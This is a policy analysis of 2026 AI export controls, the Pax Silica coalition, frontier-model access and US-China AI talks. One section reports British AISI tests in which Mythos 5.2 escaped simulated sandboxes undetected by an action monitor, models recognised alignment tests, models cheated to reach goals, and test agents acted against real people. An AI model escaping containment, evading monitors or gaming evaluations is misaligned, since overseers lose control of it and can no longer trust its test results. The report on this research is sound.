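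Nvidia earns as much from a diverted chip as from any other, so it has a commercial reason not to look too hard for diversion, but it could lose export licences over a serious breach. The US government relies on Nvidia, and on server makers and distributors further down the chain, to balance these incentives.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have changed

Singapore has mostly relied on existing laws. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. The case involved servers worth about $390 million, which went on to Malaysia. Singapore charged the men with fraud because it had no law against breaking American chip rules. Its government has said that it enforces multilaterally agreed controls and has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones, but that it expects companies not to use Singapore to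 evade them.

The lack of a common rule directly weakens enforcement here. If the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to restrict advanced AI chips, Singapore would probably have written the restriction into its own law, as it does with much of the Arrangement's control list, and its customs officers could have enforced it at the port.

Nvidia's large sales figures for Singapore are weaker evidence of smuggling than they seem, because many multinational companies handle their invoices there. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but less than 2% of its sales were shipped there.

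Malaysia went further, and since 14 July 2025 has required anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The permit gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment. It does not cover chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre and serve customers in China, and a smuggler who already lies about the user may lie to Malaysian customs too. Washington's decision sixteen months later to require licences for both countries suggests it did not think the new measures were enough.

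### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The allies' controls on chipmaking machines came earlier and went further. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China, but American companies make only some of the tools. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding but never published its text.

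Each government then changed its own law. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence. Neither country named China in its rules. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its requirement to two older models, which the United States had been controlling through a rule that applied abroad. It then made the licensing decisions for those models itself, which made the shared controls less dependent on American jurisdiction.

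The delays let Chinese companies buy machines before the rules took effect, and China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The national lists also differ in detail, and American toolmakers complain that foreign rivals can still service machines that American companies cannot. Even so, three governments that control most of the supply of essential chipmaking tools now block the sale of many of the same tools to China.

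This arrangement grew out of separate talks and needed no organisation. It worked because there were few sellers and a clear list of goods. Chips are harder to control this way because thousands of resellers and data centres handle them after they leave the factory.

### From seven signatories to twenty-five

Pax Silica is the larger and more public attempt at cooperation. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists the first signatories, in December 2025, as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and counts 25 by August 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten of them joined in the week of the June summit in Washington. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, saying it wanted secure supplies of chips and opportunities for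 European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Members have signed up to three different texts:

| Text | Signatories | What they agreed | Inspection or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | To cooperate on AI supply chains, investment security and the enforcement of national policies | None |
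| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 countries and regions | To favour regulation that promotes innovation, and to expand investment and AI exports | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 on the day of signing | To use common descriptions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, with five working groups proposed | None |

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the coalition's founding text, covers everything from mineral refining to "frontier foundation models", but its verbs are weak. In the Lithuanian government's copy, the members "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", and they "understand the importance of" cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" matters most because it leaves each government with its own rules. A member that sold chips to a known smuggler would not clearly have breached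 the declaration.

The members do say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. This too is only an aim, but a member that Washington refuses access can quote it. Washington has no comparable text to quote against a member with lax customs officers.

coreinterests, in *You Can’t Measure a Negative*, an essay on Substack, makes the institutional criticism in detail. The coalition cannot verify that a member has aligned its export controls, and it has no penalty for one that hasn't. It has no way to compensate a country that suffers Chinese retaliation, and nobody to settle a dispute if Washington restricts a partner's access. Compensation may be the most serious gap for a common control, since the cost of cutting off Chinese customers falls unevenly. The Netherlands and South Korea have far more sales to lose than Israel or Qatar.

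### The June declaration and AI safety rules

The second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, deals with regulation directly. Its signatories support frameworks that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They also plan to expand access to computing power, encourage both open and closed models, and explore exporting their AI products jointly. The text does not mention dangerous capabilities, testing before release or incident reporting.

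Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, took the statement to mean that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. MLex likewise read the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation.

The statement therefore leans against strict AI rules, but it neither commits signatories to oppose safety rules nor limits what they may regulate. It refers to "secure and trusted" AI, and a government could argue that testing models before release earns that trust. Joining the coalition does not seem to have stopped the EU from regulating, since the Commission signed the supply-chain declaration in June and began enforcing its rules for frontier models in August.

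The effect is likely to be greater on future rules than on existing ones. An official who wants to stop a new safety law can now cite a pledge with 35 signatories. The support for open models could also make it awkward to agree on common limits on releasing the weights of dangerous models.

Washington did not consistently follow the spirit of the statement. In the same month as the summit, the Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. The United States made that decision alone, under national law, rather than through the coalition. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American technological dominance.

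### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group met in San Francisco and signed a declaration that comes somewhat closer to a control. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they want to protect two categories of assets. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing methods whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

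The signatories also proposed five working groups, on

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security;
- security and resilience.

A group on security could, for instance, agree on a form that every member's customs service uses to identify the real user of a chip, but no published description gives it that task. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like legal obligations, so its effect depends on what members decide later. The State Department called the declaration "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

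Shared definitions make it easier for customs services to exchange information about goods, and the nuclear exporters also began by working out which goods mattered. But the categories are so wide that they do little to set priorities. A port crane and a rack of AI chips could both qualify, and an official could not tell from either description when to refuse a sale.

The list of ten signatories also left out Malaysia, through which chips are diverted; Taiwan, which makes most of them; and the Netherlands, which supplies machines for making them. According to an AI-written report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

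The projects attached to the coalition have moved slowly. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund, if any, the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the cargo contract. The site is small, and its search of public records may have missed spending or a contract award.

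The cargo system is the only project that might catch smugglers. It would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and speed up trusted shipments. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, Bean thinks that tracking goods in real time could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Panama is an odd place to start enforcing them, because chips going from Taiwan or Malaysia to China don't pass through its canal. Bean notes that a later phase would include India and Indonesia, which would be more useful.

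### Comparison with the early Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 as secret meetings of seven exporters, while Pax Silica launched publicly with seven countries. The nuclear group brought together countries that could sell the dangerous goods, so it included the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. Pax Silica has admitted buyers, mineral producers and investors alongside chipmakers, but it leaves out China, which makes its own AI chips. Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica's membership is also inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing.

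The secrecy of the nuclear talks caused suspicion, but the members published their guidelines in 1978, so any buyer could read the conditions. Pax Silica's declarations, by contrast, are public, but the terms that matter are in American licences that outsiders cannot read. Just Security's article on export controls and India describes a Commerce Department bureau that decides case by case without published criteria and had lost a fifth of its employees in a year.

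The largest difference is that the first nuclear guidelines, though modest, listed goods and set common conditions for selling them, while Pax Silica has neither a list nor conditions. Buyers of nuclear goods had to accept IAEA safeguards, promise not to use the goods in nuclear explosives, protect them physically and observe limits on passing them on. Pax Silica would need a rule such as a limit on how many chips each member may sell to a data centre that refuses an audit. A less ambitious start would be for members to tell one another about the licences they refuse, as the nuclear group later did.

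Outsiders resent the Pax Silica coalition. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Developing countries made similar complaints about the nuclear suppliers. The coalition also faces opposition from within. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a member, protested against a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

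Nuclear exporters organised in response to India's 1974 nuclear test and kept it out of their trade for years, whereas Pax Silica admitted India within months of forming. India's access to chips is still uncertain, however. Just Security describes Indian defence firms writing software that runs on older or locally made processors, so that an American refusal to supply chips would hurt them less. Shared export controls become less effective if members expect the main supplier to be unreliable and prepare to do without it.

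Bean sees an advantage in what he calls a hub-and-spoke model, which combines a loose joint declaration with separate agreements between Washington and each partner. It lets the United States ask the Netherlands for machines and Qatar for money. The model is weaker as a common control because the partners have few obligations to each other. If Washington relaxes its terms for one partner, the others can complain but have no vote, whereas any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked the exemption for India.

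### A rival or a dangerous capability

Critics also object, more basically, that Pax Silica is a coalition against China and has little to do with dangerous AI. Its founders come close to agreeing. In January 2026 remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg introduced it as part of a plan to "win the AI race" and make American-led systems the global default. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its purpose as competing with China on AI supply chains. Asia Times notes that the declaration never names China but is "clearly aimed at it", though it also quotes an official description of the partnership as "not about isolating others".

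What a control can achieve depends on what it targets. If a company in a member country trained a model that could design a dangerous virus, it would break no coalition rule, and the coalition's promise of access to technology might have helped it get the chips. A Chinese laboratory doing harmless medical research would face the full set of American restrictions. A control on dangerous capabilities would restrict the company and leave the laboratory alone.

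A closer precedent may be CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty, but it kept common control lists, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. It too suffered from diversion. In the 1980s a Japanese company used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machine tools suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members replaced CoCom with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement, which suggests that controls aimed at a shared rival do not outlast the rivalry.

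Supporters can reply that the two aims overlap. China is the only country outside the coalition with the companies and engineers to build many frontier models soon, so slowing it might give governments more time to agree on rules. The tools for catching smugglers would also be useful for any later treaty, which would require knowing where the world's chips are. This is a fair argument for better tracking but a weaker one for the coalition as it stands, because members have not agreed to track anything, and China has little reason to join a later system if it has mainly experienced chip controls as their target.

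Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips can serve as the single point of control, because developers keep getting more capability from the same hardware and the Chinese company DeepSeek built strong models while under restrictions. The article recommends adding limits on large training runs and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, with allies sharing the system to prevent gaps between countries. The Pax Silica coalition brings allies together but does not have such a system.

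### Checking where chips are

The most concrete change to enforcement may come from the Chip Security Act, which was still before the US Congress when Chatham House wrote about it in April 2026. The Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. The version introduced in May 2025 would give exporters six months to build some form of location check into controlled chips, and would require them to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

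A check of this kind can use the speed of light:

1. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the signal had at most 1 millisecond to travel each way. Light covers about 300 kilometres in that time, so the chip is no further away than that.

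A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore at the speed of light, and at least 26 over real cables. A dishonest owner can slow the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would fail the test because they hold no keys.

A smuggler might defeat this method by extracting the key from a chip, though that should be difficult, or by keeping the chip offline. An innocent owner's chip may also fail to reply because of a power cut, so a missing reply would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a crime. The method would not cover chips already sold unless a software update can add the check. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, but customers could choose whether to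 install it.

Nvidia has campaigned against remote shut-off switches in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that buyers would lose trust. Chinese regulators had already summoned the company in July 2025 over supposed back doors. A location check does not need a shut-off switch, but foreign customers may suspect that chips with location checks also have shut-off switches, and some could buy Chinese chips instead. The objection is stronger for governments and armed forces than for ordinary cloud companies, which already let suppliers monitor much of their equipment.

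Location checks would mainly help officials by giving them information after the sale. Officials now rely largely on buyers' promises before shipment and on occasional visits, and the Center for a New American Security noted that a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer could instead start with a list of chips that had stopped responding or had responded from too far away. The checks would be especially useful in the UAE if the requirement covered sales without a licence, because officials no longer review G42's orders in advance.

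Location checks would not have answered the harder question about Megaspeed, which is who was using its chips. A chip in Malaysia passes every location check even if a company in Beijing is using it remotely. Detecting that use requires checking customers' identities and how much computing they buy, which the November 2026 rule leaves mostly to exporters and data centres.

If American law required location checks on advanced AI chips, every partner would get chips with the same check, whatever its own deal contained, because American companies design most of these chips. But the United States could still change the rule or exempt a friendly country. Full-scope nuclear safeguards also began as an American condition, and the other suppliers later adopted them. For location checks to become a shared rule in the same way, other governments would need to see the results and have some say in what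 happens when a chip goes missing. No Pax Silica text yet provides for either.

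## Access to frontier models between governments

Most governments will never train a frontier model, however many chips they buy. They depend on the companies that build these models for information about them and for access for their banks and ministries. The leading closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, are American, so access also depends on the US government. Some governments have testing institutes that examine models before release, and others negotiate with developers to use them. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could override any such arrangement overnight.

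### Testing agreements

On 1 April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on testing AI models together. Their new AI safety institutes would develop common tests, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December. Britain also signed partnerships with Canada and Singapore that year.

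These agreements do not require anyone to hand over a model. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order that had required developers to share safety results with the government, which made American testing more dependent on voluntary cooperation (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The voluntary tests continued, and more companies joined them in May 2026.

In September 2025 the American and British governments promised closer cooperation between their institutes as part of a Technology Prosperity Deal. The United States reportedly suspended the deal in December over trade disputes. The institutes had already worked together for more than a year without it, but the suspension shows that an unrelated dispute can delay testing when it is part of a trade package.

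### Deals between companies and foreign governments

Developers also make their own agreements with governments. Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July, covering the use of AI in public services and cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's international programme backs data centres in the UAE and Norway. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

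A company can promise a foreign government only what its home government allows. In 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers by pledging to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. But a lawsuit takes months, and the EU lost its offer of Mythos within days.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before release. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies were to build a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and developers could then ask whether a new model qualified for review. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

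A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with stronger safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

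The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had bypassed the safeguards and that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. The company was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and finds the facts unclear. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, so its motives were open to question.

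Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited while Anthropic and the government discussed which foreign partners could have it.

The order shut out allied cyber defenders, the EU and testing institutes outside the United States for nearly three weeks. The official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Allied governments also needed to strengthen theirs, and had lost a tool for doing so. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told The National that the caution was meant to keep "friends and partners" from being attacked. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, since a criminal with the model could attack a hospital in Lyon as easily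 as one in Ohio, but it does not explain why the first organisations to regain access were all American.

The episode also affected other developers. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI had approval for a general launch. The government finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump. Two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an allied institute could have a valid agreement with an American company and still be unable to test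 the company's next model.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction and takes effect at once, without public comment. The department had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, and Just Security describes their normal purpose as blocking specific customers suspected of links to weapons programmes. This letter was far broader because it banned access for every foreigner in the world.

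According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on two provisions. One is a rule against helping military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither obviously justifies cutting off a Dutch bank, and Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses worried him.

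A more basic problem was that export rules may not cover remote use of a model. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Suppose an engineer in Norvia, the imaginary country from earlier sections, types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers, and the engineer never sees them. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

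The government could reply that answering questions may give the technology away gradually, because rival developers can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a method known as distillation. But the export rules exempt finished software from the ban on release to foreigners within the country, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also reply that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. That would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

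The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later. The legal question remains open, and a future administration could send the same kind of letter.

### What British testers learned about Mythos 5.2

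The experience of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can learn a lot from early access to AI models but can easily lose that access. AISI is part of a government department but has no power to demand a model. Its access to four versions of Mythos varied widely within a year.

| Model | Date | British access |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos model | April 2026 | AISI tested it and reported that it could exploit security weaknesses |
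| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | The American order barred all foreigners |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic sent it only to American testers |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | AISI tested a version before release |

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the model was Anthropic's first to bypass the institute. Anthropic said at the time that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week, so the difficulty did not affect every American company.

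The tests of Mythos 5.2 covered things an ordinary customer cannot check. Anthropic supplied a version with its safeguards turned off, and AISI asked it to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A second program monitored the model's actions, but not its written reasoning, and raised an alarm if it detected an escape. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that, in the weakest sandbox, the model refused to try in 64% of runs and, when it did try, escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

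Out of 100 runs, about 36 would be real attempts and about 16 would be undetected escapes. The monitoring program caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and a company would normally deploy the model with its safeguards on, so the 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would escape in practice. The rise from earlier models is more useful because it shows that a common method of oversight is becoming less effective.

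AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of a model considered, in 96% of cases, the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model may behave better when it treats a situation as a possible test, so good results are weaker evidence of safety. An outside government that saw only a passing result would not know that the model had considered this possibility.

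### What AISI shares with other countries

AISI published the Mythos 5.2 findings on 2 December 2026 with a technical paper that anyone can download. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes methods the institute developed with early access to Claude models. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said after the first Mythos test that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and promised to publish best practice on testing at a meeting of institutes in July.

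The published results do not fully identify every model tested. The newest model in the December study escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but AISI gave only its codename, DERWENT, and did not name its developer. If Norvia's parliament wanted to ban any model that escaped unnoticed in more than 30% of attempts on this test, its members would know that DERWENT exceeded the limit but could not find out whether their own ministries were about to buy it. Institutes may share more with each other in private, but outsiders cannot know how much.

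The institute has also been open about its own failures. In July 2026, agents that it was testing for hacking skill, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed this the following month. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Other testers can use these lessons. The accident is also a reason to be careful about how many governments receive models without safeguards, because a similar accident could happen at each additional testing site.

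### Common methods or a circle of insiders

Supporters of bilateral testing argue that common standards need common measurements, which two institutes can work out faster than fifty governments can. Events since 2024 give them some support. The American, British and Singaporean institutes, which already had bilateral ties, led the international network's first joint exercise in November 2024. The network's members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Bilateral work fed into a multilateral body within eight months.

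A developer takes a commercial risk when it hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and it is more likely to take that risk with an institute that has kept earlier secrets. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that technical credibility like AISI's, rather than competition, will make it possible to govern frontier systems. AISI found, for example, that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. Such a finding can persuade governments that distrust one another, because it does not single out one country's companies.

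Critics answer that early access lets insiders learn what the models can do, while everyone else has to take their word for it. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, makes this case in the institute's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She objects mainly to the American order of 2 June, which gives the US government access to a model before anyone else if the model passes a threshold that outsiders cannot see. "Trusted partner" is then a political label rather than a technical one, and a country that Washington excludes has no way to appeal. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models, and Lutnick held side meetings on widening access, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Such a scheme would give more countries access, but the rest still would not know how to qualify.

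Hurel's preferred contrast is the EU's AI Office, which has published legal powers to demand information and test a model. Developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator, while AISI gets deep access partly because it cannot fine anyone or stop a release. This is the hardest problem for those who hope bilateral testing will grow into international limits, because the voluntary terms that persuade a company to hand over its model would disappear if the tester could use the results against it.

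The evidence so far suggests supporters are right that AISI's published tests give other governments methods to copy. A state with enough skilled staff could repeat many of them on models it can access. Critics are also right about the limits, since no testing agreement has yet led two governments to agree on a result that would stop a release. Britain's good relations did not prevent its testers from losing access in June along with everyone else's. A testing partnership can build common standards only if the developer's home government lets it continue, and the United States has not published its rules for deciding this.

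Hurel proposes that governments and developers agree on a few basics now, including what each level of access means and what triggers a review. Developers would also benefit, because each currently bargains with Washington on its own. Some details would have to stay secret, since a published list of hacking tests could help a developer train its model to pass them.

### Why open-weight models escape

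Everything described so far assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Users of an open-weight model run their own copies, and users with modest skill can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot cut off these users by closing their accounts, and a letter like Lutnick's would have no effect on the copies.

Open weights make testing easier. In 2025 the American centre for AI testing evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by downloading them, without needing an agreement. Norvia could do the same, which answers much of the critics' complaint that only insiders see the evidence. But once a model's weights are published, testers who find a dangerous ability can only warn people, not ask the developer to fix it before release as they could with a closed model.

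Legal controls are also weak. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they do little once weights are public. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models within the United States. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. For example, a government could act before a developer publishes the weights, or restrict the chips used to train the model.

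The most popular open models are Chinese, so the United States cannot control their release. RUSI reports that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Chatham House also argues that British start-ups need cheap open models to compete with established companies, so a government that restricted them would hurt its own firms.

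A government can do little to control an open-weight model once it has been released. Washington could force Anthropic to switch off a model worldwide within hours, but it has no similar way to withdraw the copies of Qwen that companies already run. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall them either if they turned out to help people build weapons.

The June order probably made the problem worse. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers would conclude they should not build their future on American AI. In Britain, researchers at the University of Surrey advised the government to protect itself against a "foreign kill switch" by running frontier models locally, which is much easier with open weights. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen. These governments had reasons to want models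 of their own before June, including cost and language, so the order may have strengthened an existing trend.

Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, though specialists dispute the exact gap. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability out of closed models would therefore work for roughly that long, unless the developers of open models accepted the same limit. Defenders could use that time to fix software, as Anthropic intended when it first gave Mythos to a small group of companies in April. A lasting limit would require governments to check open models developed in their countries before release, and most of the strongest now come from China.

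## AI talks and chip sales between the United States and China

The United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a worldwide limit on frontier AI could be nearly useless if either government stayed out. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times, set up a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. Meanwhile, the US government kept changing the terms for American companies to sell AI chips to China.

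### Geneva and Beijing

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and Chinese officials protested American restrictions, according to SecurityWeek. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

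Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol on AI safety and said the United States could discuss the subject because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). China announced a new intergovernmental dialogue. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, saw no structural change in the relationship and noted that neither side had announced new export controls.

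Some of Washington's reasons for talking had little to do with setting limits. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks would show the United States how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. A government that wants this information may have no interest in a treaty.

### Two versions of the September agreement

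On 20 September in New York, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At the White House, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Each government published its own text at the end of the visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

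The two governments' wording is close enough that their delegations must have negotiated it. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term China's text does not use. Trump prefers this name for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. The two governments would need to agree on which systems a limit covers, and they have not yet published a shared name for the technology.

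CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Even a modest written agreement can be useful, because either side can quote it to the other.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement listed neither subject.

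Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

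The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from press coverage. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish them and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The site mostly aggregates other news, and Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails. Nobody has published a list of the guardrails, so it is impossible to tell whether either country has changed anything because of them.

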